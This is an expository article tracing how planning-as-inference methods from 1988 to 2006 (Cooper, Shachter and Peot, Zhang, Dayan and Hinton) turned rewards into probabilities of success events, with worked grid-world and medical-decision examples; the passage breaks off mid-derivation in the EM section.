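# Planning by conditioning on success: how early inference methods turned reward into the probability of an event, 1988–2006

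## Decisions, networks and the idea of observing success in advance

Planning as inference is a family of artificial intelligence methods that choose actions using the kind of probabilistic reasoning statisticians use to explain data. The planner starts with a probability model of actions and their consequences, treats success as already observed, and computes which actions would account for it. Toussaint (2009), in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, compared this with sensor processing, where a program infers a hidden state of the world from measurements. In planning, the program infers actions from goals, which he described as "mental observations" of future events. In his example, someone walks past an advertisement for ice cream and imagines eating one later. Inference then fills in the events between the present and that imagined future, including the next step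 to take.

The idea goes back at least to 1988, when Cooper showed in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* that algorithms for computing probabilities could also solve decision problems. Researchers still use it. For example, *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) treats a complete rule of behaviour as the unknown to infer. The event that planners pretend to have observed has changed over the years.

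### A decision problem on four cells

In a simple example, a robot starts in the lower left cell of a two-by-two grid, and the exit is the upper right cell. The robot has two moves, each either up or right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, except from the lower right cell, which is icy and where the probability is 0.5. A failed move leaves the robot where it is. The robot receives 10 for entering the exit, 5 for entering the icy cell (which holds a coin), −1 for pushing against the outer wall and 0 for anything else.

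The state is the cell the robot stands in, and the reward is the number that follows each move. The chances of the next cell and the next reward depend only on the current cell and the current action, which makes the problem a Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the formalism in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their widely used textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. They treat this condition as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process, meaning that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the ice wore away a little at each crossing, the cell alone would not be enough, and the modeller would have to add a count of crossings to the state.

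A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. "Up from the lower left, right from the upper left" is part of one. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, whatever the robot observes on the way. The two can lead to different actions when a move fails. If the first move up leaves the robot at the start, a robot following the policy tries up again, while one following the plan (up, right) goes right, onto the ice.

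To compare plans one needs a single figure for a whole sequence of rewards. The return is their sum, usually with later rewards discounted:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ⁻¹ times what it would count for at once. The expected return is the average of this sum over chance. Take γ = 0.9 and the plan (right, up). The robot reaches the coin with probability 0.9, which contributes 4.5, and goes on to the exit with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which contributes 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. The expected return is 8.55. The plan (up, right) reaches the exit with probability 0.81. It also has a 0.09 chance of ending on the coin, because a failed first move leaves the robot at the start and the second move then takes it onto the ice. Its expected return is 0.9 × (8.1 + 0.45), or about 7.70. By this standard the robot should go for the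 coin first.

### Networks, evidence and posteriors

A Bayesian network, which Cooper and his contemporaries called a belief network, is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes represent random variables and its arrows represent dependencies between them. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the values of the nodes that point to it. Cooper's smallest example is a chain of three true-or-false variables, A → B → C. A could be a disease, C a finding, and B the bodily process by which the disease produces the finding. A is true with probability 0.4. B is true with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. C is true with probability 0.7 if B is true and 0.2 if B is false.

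Now a doctor observes the finding. "C is true" becomes the evidence, a value fixed before inference. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the evidence. If the patient has the disease, the finding occurs with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60; if not, with probability 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by the prior probability of its hypothesis, which gives 0.24 for the disease and 0.15 against it, and divides by the total. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which for the disease is 0.24/0.39, or about 0.62. This inference goes from effect to cause, against the direction of the network's arrows.

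A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the same variables over a series of time steps. The robot's network has nodes for three successive cells, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and for two actions, A₁ and A₂. Arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to S₂, and from S₂ and A₂ to S₃, and the tables at S₂ and S₃ hold the slip probabilities. To represent a policy, the modeller adds an arrow from each cell to the action taken there, and the tables at the action nodes hold the policy. An open-loop plan leaves those arrows out. Verma and Rao (2005) drew both versions in *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments*, with the version without them for an agent that knows its starting point and receives no observations afterwards.

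The mathematics treats an action the same way as a cell or a sensor reading. As Toussaint stressed, the algorithm only computes what fixing one variable implies for the others. One can therefore fix a future variable and infer a present action.

### Bayes' rule applied to a plan

Enter two pieces of evidence into the robot's network: S₁ is the lower left cell, and S₃ is the exit. The exit is then a goal state, the particular state that the robot is to reach, treated as if someone had already seen the robot there. The unknowns are the two actions and the cell in between. Bayes' rule for a whole plan reads

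P(actions | success) = P(success | actions) × P(actions) / P(success).

The denominator does not depend on the plan. If the modeller also gives every plan the same prior probability, P(actions) is a constant too, and

P(actions | success) ∝ P(success | actions).

Verma and Rao used this equivalence. With a uniform prior over actions, the action sequence most likely to reach the goal is also the most probable sequence given that the agent reached the goal.

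The robot has four possible plans on the four cells, each with prior probability 0.25. Two of them, (up, up) and (right, right), cannot reach the exit. The plan (up, right) reaches it with probability 0.81 and (right, up) with probability 0.45. The probability of success over all four is 1.26/4 = 0.315, so the posterior is about 0.64 for (up, right), 0.36 for (right, up) and zero for the others. Conditioning on success also gives a probability of about 0.64 that the robot passed through the upper left cell in the middle of the episode.

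The equal priors affect the result. If the designer had built the model from records of a robot that habitually went right first, the priors might be 0.6 for (right, up), 0.2 for (up, right) and 0.1 for each remaining plan. Multiplying prior by chance of success now gives 0.27 for (right, up) and 0.162 for (up, right), so the plan over the ice has a posterior of 0.625, although its chance of success is still only 0.45. A posterior over actions combines how well an action works with how likely it was beforehand. This is correct for inferring what an agent probably did, but it is a sound guide to what to do only if the prior is neutral or expresses something the designer wants the plan to respect, such as a penalty for effort.

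### Goals have probabilities, rewards do not

The calculation from the exit favours (up, right), although (right, up) has the higher expected return. The calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the network has nodes for cells and actions and none for the coin, worth 5, that the robot receives on the ice.

The basic difficulty for planning as inference is that a reward is, in Sutton and Barto's words, "a simple number", and a number has no probability. An event such as "the robot is at the exit after two moves" either happens or does not, so it has a probability and one can condition on it. One can also condition on the event of receiving a reward of 5, but then the 5 is only a label, and the calculation would be the same if the coin were worth 500.

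A goal is easy to translate into rewards. If a robot receives 1 for standing at the exit at the end and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, its expected return equals the probability that it ends there, because the average of a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 is the probability of the 1. Rewards can also express tradeoffs. Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that earns 1 for every empty can it collects and −3 whenever its battery dies and it needs rescuing. One rescue therefore cancels out three cans, and no single state of the office represents that tradeoff. Sutton and Barto also put forward a "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The hypothesis holds only under certain conditions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to specify completely.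 A planner who accepts the hypothesis still has to find an event to condition on.

Planning over several time steps adds another obstacle. Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, pointed out that an expected return is a sum over time steps, while the likelihood of a series of observations in a Markov model is usually a product over them. Giving each reward its own probability does not by itself make multiplying the probabilities equivalent to adding the rewards.

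### Three success events and two questions

A success event is the binary event that a planning model treats as having occurred. The history of the subject has produced three kinds.

One kind of success is reaching a goal state in the modelled world. The planner fixes the start and goal states as evidence, as with the robot's exit, and infers the actions between them. Such a model has no rewards.

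Another way to turn reward into a probability is to rescale it linearly. The planner rescales the rewards so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, then uses each result as the probability that a new binary variable equals 1. Cooper did this to the value node of an influence diagram, which holds the worth of each outcome. For MDPs, Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, started with binary rewards and noted that these can represent any average reward between 0 and 1, which covers the general case after rescaling. The planner can also rescale the total reward instead of each reward separately. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) describes a single binary node whose probability depends on the normalised cumulative reward.

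The remaining kind is a binary variable whose probability is an exponentiated reward. Verma and Rao (2006), in *Planning and Acting in Uncertain Environments using Probabilistic Inference*, shifted the rewards so that the largest was 0, then added a binary node at every time step with probability exp(reward/λ), with an optional discount on the reward. They set all these nodes to 1 as evidence. Later authors call such a node an optimality variable. The designer chooses the constant λ, called the temperature. Because exp(a) × exp(b) = exp(a + b), the product of the probabilities along any one course of events depends only on the sum of the rewards.

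On the robot's four possible rewards the two constructions give these probabilities for a single step:

| Outcome of the step | Reward | Linearly rescaled | Exponentiated, λ = 5 | Exponentiated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the exit | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches the coin | 5 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Any other move | 0 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
| Pushes against the wall | −1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.00002 |

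The outcomes rank in the same order in every column, but how far a coin falls below an exit varies widely between columns. Under exponentiation, this gap depends on λ.

A success event is observable if someone with a complete record of the episode, including every cell, action and reward, could say whether it happened. Its probability is then a forecast that can be tested. If the model is right, a robot that runs the plan (up, right) a thousand times should end at the exit in about 810 of the runs. A model whose forecasts fail such a test needs correcting, whatever plan it recommends.

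The other question is whether maximizing the event's probability gives the best plan. The best plan is the one with the highest expected return if the task has rewards, or the highest probability of reaching the goal if it has only a goal. The answer may depend on what the planner computes as well as on the event. A planner can look for the best single action, the best sequence or the best policy, and it can average over the unknown states or pick out the most likely ones. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, found that the literature is inconsistent about which type of inference "planning as inference" refers to, so two methods may condition on the same event and still recommend different actions.

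## 1988–1998: utility as the probability of a binary node

### Influence diagrams

By the 1980s decision analysts had a graphical notation for choices under uncertainty, the influence diagram. It is a Bayesian network with added decision nodes and a value node. A decision node lists the available alternatives and has no probabilities, because the decision maker sets it. The value node holds a number for how good each combination of its parents' values is, where its parents are the nodes that point to it. Arrows into chance nodes have their usual Bayesian network meaning. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision maker will know the value at its tail before deciding. Analysts also assume that the decision maker remembers at each decision everything known at earlier ones.

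Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, used the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella to work. The value node, satisfaction, has arrows from the weather and the umbrella decision. The umbrella decision has an arrow from the weather forecast, which the person hears before deciding, but none from the weather itself. In a longer version, the person first picks a television station to watch, which affects the information available for the umbrella decision.

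To his chain from disease (A) to finding (C), Cooper added a decision D with two alternatives, which in the medical reading are treatments, and a value node V. The arrow from C to D means that the doctor sees the finding before choosing. The arrows from A and D to V mean that the result depends on the disease and the treatment:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | −1 |
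| Action 2 | −3 | 7 |

The task is to find the action with the highest expected value given what the doctor knows. With a single payoff and no later rewards, expected value is the same as expected return.

Analysts first solved such problems by unfolding the diagram into a decision tree and working back from its ends, as Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (1994) recount in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*. In 1986 Shachter published an algorithm that worked on the diagram directly, removing nodes and reversing arrows until only the value of the best policy remained. Cooper wanted to solve the problem with any program for Bayesian networks, whether exact, approximate or heuristic, but such programs did not handle decision or value nodes.

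### Cooper's conversion

Cooper first turned each decision node into a chance node. He deleted the arrows into it, kept a separate list of what the decision maker knows at each decision, and gave every alternative a prior probability strictly between 0 and 1. Any such priors work, because his procedure always fixes the decision before it computes a probability.

He then made the value node binary, with the values T (true) and F (false), and turned the value function v into a table of probabilities:

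P(V = T | parents) = (v + k₂) / k₁

Here k₁ is the maximum of v minus its minimum, and k₂ is the negative of the minimum. In the example, k₁ = 7 − (−3) = 10 and k₂ = 3, so the values −3, −1, 4 and 7 become 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1. The result is an ordinary Bayesian network of five chance nodes.

To make a decision, the program enters the finding and one of the actions as evidence and computes the probability that V = T. It does the same for the other action and picks the one with the higher result. Given the finding, the disease has probability 0.24/0.39, or about 0.615, so

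P(V = T | Action 1, finding) = 0.7 × 0.615 + 0.2 × 0.385 ≈ 0.51

P(V = T | Action 2, finding) = 0 × 0.615 + 1 × 0.385 ≈ 0.38

Multiplying these probabilities by k₁ and subtracting k₂ recovers the expected values, about 2.1 for Action 1 and 0.8 for Action 2. These match the values calculated from the original table. For Action 1, that calculation is 4 × 0.615 − 1 × 0.385 ≈ 2.1.

The finding changes the decision. Without it, the disease has probability 0.4, and the success probabilities are 0.40 for Action 1 and 0.60 for Action 2. These correspond to expected values of 1 and 3, so the doctor should choose Action 2. Cooper stressed that his method accepts such evidence before it solves the decision problem. This mattered for medical expert systems because some facts about a patient are usually known on arrival.

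### Why the map must be linear

The agreement between the two calculations holds for every influence diagram with one value node. Write d for the decision, e for the evidence and x for the parents of V whose values are still unknown. Rearranging Cooper's formula gives v = k₁P(V = T | d, x) − k₂, where the evidence fixes any remaining parents of V. Putting this into the definition of expected value gives

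Σₓ v(d, x) P(x | d, e) = Σₓ [k₁P(V = T | d, x) − k₂] P(x | d, e) = k₁P(V = T | d, e) − k₂.

Taking the expectation leaves the constant k₂ unchanged because the probabilities of x add up to 1. Since k₁ is positive, the action with the higher probability of V = T always has the higher expected value. The range k₁ could be zero only if all outcomes had the same value, in which case all actions would have the same expected value.

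No other kind of map gives this guarantee. Suppose that f converts values into probabilities, and take any value v between the worst and the best. One action yields v for certain. Another yields the best value with probability p and the worst otherwise, with p chosen so that both actions have the same expected value. Any increase in p makes the gamble better than the certain v, and any decrease makes it worse. For the success probabilities to rank the two actions correctly in all these cases, f(v) must equal p × f(best) + (1 − p) × f(worst). So f(v) lies on the straight line between f(worst) and f(best) for every v. Economists know this result in another form, which Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995) restate in *Expected Utility without Utility*: the utility function that represents a person's preferences over gambles is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies it by a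 positive factor and adds a constant.

A mapping from values to probabilities that preserves only the order of the outcomes can lead to the wrong action. If Cooper had squared his four probabilities, they would have been 0.49, 0.04, 0 and 1, in the same order as before. Given the finding, Action 1 would have a success probability of about 0.32 and Action 2 would still have 0.38, so the doctor would choose the treatment with the lower expected value. Squaring lowers the probability assigned to the middling value, 4, but leaves that of the best value, 7, at 1, which favours the riskier treatment. Later models exponentiate rewards, which is also a nonlinear transformation.

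The straight line that maps utility to probability can have any positive slope that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Cooper's constants use the whole interval, but the recommended actions would be the same with a flatter line.

### Several decisions in a row

With several decisions the best first choice depends on what the decision maker will do later, after seeing more. Cooper dealt with this by recursion. Let e be everything known at decision i, and let o stand for the observations that arrive between decision i and the next one. The highest attainable probability of success from decision i onwards is

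fᵢ(e) = max over dᵢ of Σₒ P(o | dᵢ, e) × fᵢ₊₁(e, dᵢ, o).

After the last decision, o stands for the parents of V that are still unknown, and the final f is the entry in V's table. The maximum expected value is k₁f₁(e) − k₂. Averaging and maximizing leave the two constants unchanged, so the program converts back to the original units only at the end. Cooper noted that the general form of this recursion was not new, since Bellman had used similar functions for dynamic programming in the 1950s. Cooper's contribution was to write it in terms of quantities that a belief-network program can compute.

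Suppose the doctor in the example first decides whether to order the test that reveals the finding, and that ordering it subtracts 0.3 from the value of the outcome. The worst possible value is now −3.3, so k₁ = 10.3 and k₂ = 3.3. Without the test, the best treatment is Action 2, with an expected value of 3 and a success probability of 6.3/10.3, or about 0.61. With the test, the finding turns up with probability 0.39, in which case the doctor chooses Action 1 and the success probability is about 0.49. Otherwise the doctor chooses Action 2, and the success probability is about 0.72. The average over the two test results is about 0.63, which corresponds to an expected value of 3.18, so the doctor should order the test.

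The recursion in effect builds a decision tree and solves it as it goes. With ten decisions, each having two alternatives and followed by an observation with two possible results, the tree has 4¹⁰ paths, or a little over a million. But the program does not have to store large tables of intermediate results, which Cooper counted as an advantage over Shachter's approach. Two standard ways of reducing computation in influence diagrams also apply here. Where the conditions for dynamic programming hold, the program can solve each subproblem once and reuse the answer. It can also eliminate an unobserved node once instead of on every path. In the example, this replaces B with a direct table from disease to finding, with entries 0.60 and 0.25.

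Even with these reductions in computation, inference can be slow. Cooper had shown in 1987 that inference in belief networks is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all of them. He was therefore interested in approximate algorithms, and he described how two types would work on decisions. One type computes upper and lower bounds on a probability and tightens them as it runs. The program can stop as soon as the lower bound for one action exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. For example, if it had established that Action 1 succeeds with probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and Action 2 with probability between 0.33 and 0.43, it could stop and choose Action 1.

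The other type simulates the network at random many times for each action and reports an estimate with a standard error. Cooper warned that the simulation method he had in mind generally converges very slowly when there are many pieces of evidence or the evidence is improbable. In his scheme, only the findings and decisions are evidence, and the simulation estimates the probability that V = T. If a program instead enters success as evidence, convergence is generally even slower when success is improbable.

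### Success as evidence

Cooper's procedure fixes an action and computes the probability of success. Four years later, Shachter and Peot reversed the query by treating success as observed. They replaced the value node with a binary utility node U, whose probability of being 1 is the utility rescaled as in Cooper's formula, and entered U = 1 as evidence. They kept the arrows from relevant information into each decision node and gave each decision's alternatives equal prior probabilities. The program then computes the joint posterior of the decision and the information available to the decision maker. For each possible state of that information, the best alternative is the one with the highest posterior.

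On Cooper's example, with priors of 0.5 for each action, this single query gives the following probabilities for the four combinations of action and finding:

| | Finding present | Finding absent |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| Action 2 | 0.150 | 0.450 |

The doctor compares the entries within each column and gets a complete rule, which is to take Action 1 if the finding is present and Action 2 if it is absent. Cooper's procedure would need a separate query for every pair of action and finding. When the rule replaces the equal priors in the network, the probability of U = 1 is 0.648, which corresponds to an expected value of 3.48.

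Shachter and Peot noted that it may seem surprising to pick "the most likely alternative given the best possible outcome". Their proof applies the Bayes' rule argument for plans separately to each state of the available information. With equal priors, an alternative's posterior is proportional to its probability of success, which is a linear function of its expected value. Unlike Cooper, Shachter and Peot cannot leave the priors arbitrary. In the example, any prior below about 0.43 for Action 1 would make Action 2 more probable after the finding, even though Action 2 has the lower expected value.

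Even with equal priors, a program still has to choose the action with the highest posterior probability. Given the finding and success, Action 1 has probability 0.198/0.348, or about 0.57, and Action 2 has 0.43. Drawing an action at random from this posterior would give an expected value of about 1.5, against 2.1 for always taking Action 1.

The posterior of 0.57 reflects only the ratio of the two success probabilities, not how confident the doctor should be in Action 1, which is certainly the better choice under the model. The linear map preserves the ranking of the actions, but the gap between their posteriors depends on where the modeller sets the zero of the scale. If the zero were at −103 instead of −3, with k₁ = 110, the success probabilities would be about 0.955 and 0.944, and the posterior of Action 1 would fall to about 0.503. Action 1 would still rank first, and the expected values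 would still convert back to 2.1 and 0.8.

With several decisions, Shachter and Peot's method works backwards from the last one. In the umbrella problem with the television stations, the program first finds the best umbrella decision for every state of the relevant information. It writes this rule into the network as a table of zeros and ones, replacing the equal priors on the umbrella decision, and then chooses the station. If the equal priors stayed, it would choose a station for someone who decides at random whether to take an umbrella.

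Shachter and Peot then dropped the rescaling. They used clustering algorithms, which group a network's variables into overlapping clusters arranged in a tree and pass tables of numbers between neighbouring clusters. These algorithms multiply and add, so they work equally well on numbers outside the interval from 0 to 1. Shachter and Peot therefore entered the original values for V = 1 and the number 1 for V = 0. They called the result a valuation because its two entries no longer add up to 1. For Action 1 and the finding in Cooper's example, the entry for V = 1 sums to 4 × 0.24 − 1 × 0.15 = 0.81, and the entry for V = 0 sums to 0.39, the probability of the finding. Their ratio, about 2.1, is the expected value and does not need to be converted back to the original scale.

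This version is more convenient, but "V = 1" now only labels a table of values and has no probability. Shachter and Peot also showed that, with a suitably arranged tree, the program can solve all the decisions in one pass by maximising over each decision and summing over each chance variable in the right order.

### Smaller queries and the direct route

A program that conditions on one success event for the whole problem must use the whole network in every query. Zhang (1998), in *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams*, avoided this by splitting the diagram at the last decision. He called the part that matters for that decision the tail and the rest the body. His method solves the last decision within the tail, then replaces the tail with a new value node that holds the best value still attainable in each state of the relevant information. The body, with this node attached, is an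 influence diagram with one fewer decision, and the method repeats until none remain.

Zhang's method also allows several value nodes whose values add up. He converted each one separately, shifting its values if necessary to make them non-negative and dividing by its maximum Mᵥ. The score of an alternative d, given the relevant information r, is

Σᵥ Mᵥ × P(v = 1 | r, d).

Multiplying by Mᵥ restores the original units. If one value node has a maximum of 10 and a success probability of 0.5, and another has a maximum of 100 and a success probability of 0.2, they contribute 5 and 20. The program computes the probability of each node's success event separately, then adds the scaled results. Entering all the success events as evidence at once would combine their probabilities as a product, but the rewards have to be summed. Shachter and Peot had met this problem when they applied their clusters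 to Markov decision processes. Their algorithm easily handled a total value that was a product of non-negative factors, but for a sum they had to keep each term as a separate variable and define an extra operation to combine them.

Zhang illustrated the saving on a problem from Jensen and colleagues, with twelve chance variables, four decisions and four value terms. At the last decision, the tail has six nodes, and the decision maker remembers seven earlier decisions and observations, only two of which are relevant to the choice. If every variable had two values, a table over the decision and all seven would have 256 entries, while a table over the decision and the two relevant ones would have 8.

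Zhang presented smaller tables and a smaller network as advantages over Shachter and Peot's method. The advantage in table size is less clear than he suggested, because Shachter and Peot had already restricted each decision node's parents to the relevant information. The smaller network is a more substantial advantage, because their general method keeps the part of the network that belongs to decisions it has already solved.

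Jensen and colleagues left the values as they are instead of converting them, and gave each cluster of variables one table of probabilities and one of utilities. When the program combines clusters, it multiplies the probability tables and adds the utility tables. It eliminates a chance variable by summing and a decision by taking the maximum, and the order matters. In Cooper's example without the finding, averaging over the disease and then choosing an action gives an expected value of 3. Choosing an action separately for each state of the disease and then averaging gives 5.8, which only a doctor who already knew the disease could achieve. Jensen and colleagues therefore arranged the clusters in what they called a strong junction tree, which makes the program eliminate variables in the reverse of the order in which the decision maker sets or learns them. The computation for each step is proportional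 to the size of the tables involved, and a table grows exponentially with the number of its variables.

Neither the direct method nor its answers involve a success event, so the case for the binary node depended on convenience and the amount of computation. Zhang compared his method with Shenoy's fusion algorithm, a direct method that he considered basically equivalent to that of Jensen and colleagues. He showed that his method needs at most 1 + m times as much arithmetic as Shenoy's at each decision, where m is the number of value nodes in the tail, if it uses variable elimination for inference and removes the variables in the same order. He argued that it would usually need less on large problems. These comparisons are of operation counts, not measured running times.

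Zhang also argued, as Cooper had ten years earlier, that converting an influence diagram to a Bayesian network lets the user choose any inference algorithm and benefit from future improvements. Zhang knew of no approximate algorithms for influence diagrams, but there were many for Bayesian networks.

### Does V = T name an event?

Cooper defined V = T only through its probabilities. Suppose that a patient has the finding, receives Action 1 and turns out to have the disease. This outcome has a value of 4, and the model gives V = T a probability of 0.7. Nothing else in the patient's record could show whether V was true or false, except when the probability is 0 or 1. V = T is therefore not an observable event, and a hospital that gave Action 1 to a thousand patients with the finding could not count the 508 successes that the model predicts. It could check whether the average value was about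 2.1, which is the same forecast in the original units.

V = T can also occur without the best outcome, despite Shachter and Peot's phrase. With equal priors, and given the finding and success, the outcome worth 7 has a probability of 0.43, the outcome worth 4 has 0.48, and the outcome worth −1 has 0.09.

V is similar in form to a device for handling uncertain observations that Shachter describes in his chapter *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*. He writes that treating a variable as observed is absolute, so a factory manager who is unsure of a test result should not enter the result itself as evidence. Instead, the manager should add a node for the test report, specify how likely that report would be under each possible result, and enter the report as evidence. Cooper's table likewise specifies how likely V = T is under each outcome, and entering V = T as evidence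 shifts probability towards the better outcomes, although nobody actually observes V.

One way to interpret V = T predates Cooper's paper. Shachter and Peot cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games and a textbook by Raiffa for the rescaling of values into utilities. In that tradition, the utility of an outcome is a probability in a reference lottery. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) explain the procedure in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*. The decision maker compares having the outcome for certain with a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the value of p that makes the two equally good. For the outcome worth 4 in Cooper's example, p should be 0.7.

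We can then read V = T as winning the best prize after trading the actual outcome for an equivalent lottery ticket. When the finding is present, Action 1 leads to a ticket with a 0.7 chance of winning if the patient has the disease and a 0.2 chance if not. Its overall chance of winning is 0.51, against 0.38 for Action 2. Both actions now offer the same two prizes, so anyone who prefers the better prize will want the higher chance of it. The lottery reading explains why a reasonable person who is willing to substitute equivalent tickets for outcomes would maximise P(V = T). Cooper's algebra shows only that maximising P(V = T) also maximises expected value.

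The lottery also provides a way to obtain the numbers, which Cooper took as given, and it shows when his linear formula is wrong. If the four values were profits in thousands of pounds, a cautious owner might give up a certain profit of 4 only if the chance of making 7, rather than losing 3, were at least 0.85. The entry in V's table should then be 0.85, not the 0.7 that linear rescaling gives. Cooper's formula is correct for values that already include the decision maker's attitude to risk.

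However, the lottery is hypothetical. The owner only has to say which ticket would be acceptable, and then keeps the actual profit. Bordley and LiCalzi report that Howard, as well as Behn and Vaupel, called utility a "preference probability" and carefully distinguished it from real probabilities, because it corresponds to no potentially observable event.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi's target reading starts from the fact that a utility function rescaled to run from 0 to 1 has the mathematical properties of a cumulative distribution function. U(x) can therefore be treated as the probability that an uncertain target is at most x. If the target is independent of the outcome X, the expected utility of X equals the probability that X reaches the target. For Cooper's table, the target is a number drawn uniformly between −3 and 7. An outcome worth 4 reaches it with probability 7/10 and an outcome worth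 −1 with probability 2/10, as in his conversion. This reading makes V = T the event that the outcome's value is at least as high as the target.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi worked with gambles whose probabilities are given. Bordley and LiCalzi proved the corresponding result for Savage's axioms, which cover decision makers who form their own probabilities. If someone's choices satisfy the axioms, nobody can tell from those choices whether the person is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

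The uncertain target also explains the shape of the utility function. A cautious person's utility for money rises steeply at first and then flattens out, which corresponds to a target that is probably low, since a large gain beyond such a target adds little. If the target is probably close to the person's present wealth, the curve is S-shaped, and the person is cautious about gains but takes risks to avoid losses, as psychologists have often observed.

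The target sometimes exists outside the model. Bordley and LiCalzi mention firms that try to meet their customers' requirements without knowing exactly what those requirements are. For such a firm, V = T means that the product met the requirement, and the firm can find out whether it did once the customer has responded. For an individual with ordinary preferences over money, it is harder to say what the target is. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest the value of walking away from the gamble, a minimum acceptable level of wealth that the person knows only roughly, or a standard of what it is fair for such a person to expect, but they admit that none of the three completely convinces them.

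The equivalence with expected utility also requires the target to be independent of the option being evaluated. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of two share portfolios with the same nominal return, one earned under high inflation and the other under low. An investor whose target rises with prices is more likely to meet it in the second case, and no single utility for the nominal return can represent this. A similar problem arises when people raise their targets because they are offered something promising. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* (2006) shows that a utility function over several attributes, such as health and cost, cannot always be read as a probability of meeting targets, although this reading works well for a single attribute. Cooper's diagram avoids this difficulty because its value node has already reduced each outcome to one number.

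A modeller who wants V = T to be observable can add the target to the network as a separate node, with an arrow to V. V is then true exactly when the outcome reaches the target, and a record of the episode that includes the target shows whether it did. For the firm, the target would be the customer's requirement. For Cooper's doctor, it would be a number drawn at random between −3 and 7. The doctor could draw one for each patient and count the successes, but the count would only be a noisier measurement of the treatment's average value.

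## 1997: reward as a likelihood to be raised by expectation maximisation

Shachter and Peot computed the posterior over actions once and took the most probable action. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a method that adopts the whole posterior as the next policy and then conditions on success again. In their setting, the learner picks one action, receives a reward, and the trial ends. The learner needs only a record of the reward that followed each action, not a network of causes and effects.

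### The relative payoff procedure

The method was eight years old. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989), a survey of ways to train neural networks, describes a network whose connections are random switches. On each trial, every switch closes with its own probability, independently of the others, and only closed switches pass on a signal. The whole network's behaviour then receives a single score, called the reinforcement. After many trials, the relative payoff procedure sets each switch's probability of closing to the fraction of the total reinforcement that arrived while that switch was closed.

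Suppose a switch starts with a 0.5 probability of closing and closes in 50 of 100 trials. If the reinforcement totals 40 over those trials and 20 over the other 50, the new probability is 40/60, or 0.67. The reinforcement must not be negative, because the fraction could then fall outside the range 0 to 1. If the total over the open trials were −20, the fraction would be 40/20 = 2.

Hinton also gave a cautious version that adjusts the switches' probabilities after every trial. If a trial earns reinforcement R, the probability p that a switch is closed rises by εR(1 − p) if the switch was closed and falls by εRp if it was open, where ε is a small constant. On average, p changes by εp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the mean reinforcements with the switch closed and open. The relative payoff procedure makes the same change but replaces ε with 1 divided by the overall mean reinforcement,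 so p jumps by 0.17 in the example. Hinton could justify small steps as approximate hill climbing, but not large ones. He knew "of no proof" that the procedure always raised the expected reinforcement, although in practice it always did. Dayan and Hinton mapped the procedure onto a form of expectation maximisation and found conditions that guarantee an increase.

### A lower bound on expected reward

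Expectation maximisation (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977, fits the parameters of a model when some of its variables are hidden. For example, a researcher might have the heights of a thousand adults, but no record of their sex, and want the average height of each sex. EM starts from a guess at the two averages. The E step uses the guess to calculate the probability that each person is male or female. The M step recomputes the averages, weighting each person's height by those probabilities. The two steps alternate, and no round lowers the likelihood of the recorded heights.

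In the reward problem the hidden variable is the action, the parameters are the action probabilities π(a), and the data consist of one success. Let r(a) be the expected reward of action a. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, r(a) can serve as the probability of a success event R = 1, and the likelihood of success is the expected reward:

P(R = 1) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) = J(π).

In *Learning Model-free Robot Control by a Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, Vlassis, Toussaint and colleagues (2009) describe this as treating rewards as "probabilities of some fictitious events". EM is usually used to fit a model to observed data, such as people's heights, but here the learner adjusts its own behaviour to make an assumed success likely.

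The derivation rests on Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For any distribution q over the actions,

log J(π) = log Σₐ q(a) × π(a)r(a)/q(a) ≥ Σₐ q(a) log[π(a)r(a)/q(a)].

Call the right-hand side F(q, π). The E step makes F as large as possible for the current policy. The two sides are equal when π(a)r(a)/q(a) is the same for every action, which gives

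q(a) = π_old(a) r(a) / J(π_old).

By Bayes' rule, this is the posterior probability of the action given success. The M step holds q fixed and looks for the policy that maximises F. Only the term Σₐ q(a) log π(a) depends on the policy, and it is largest when π equals q. The update is therefore

π_new(a) = π_old(a) r(a) / J(π_old),

so each action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its expected reward. The expected reward cannot fall, because

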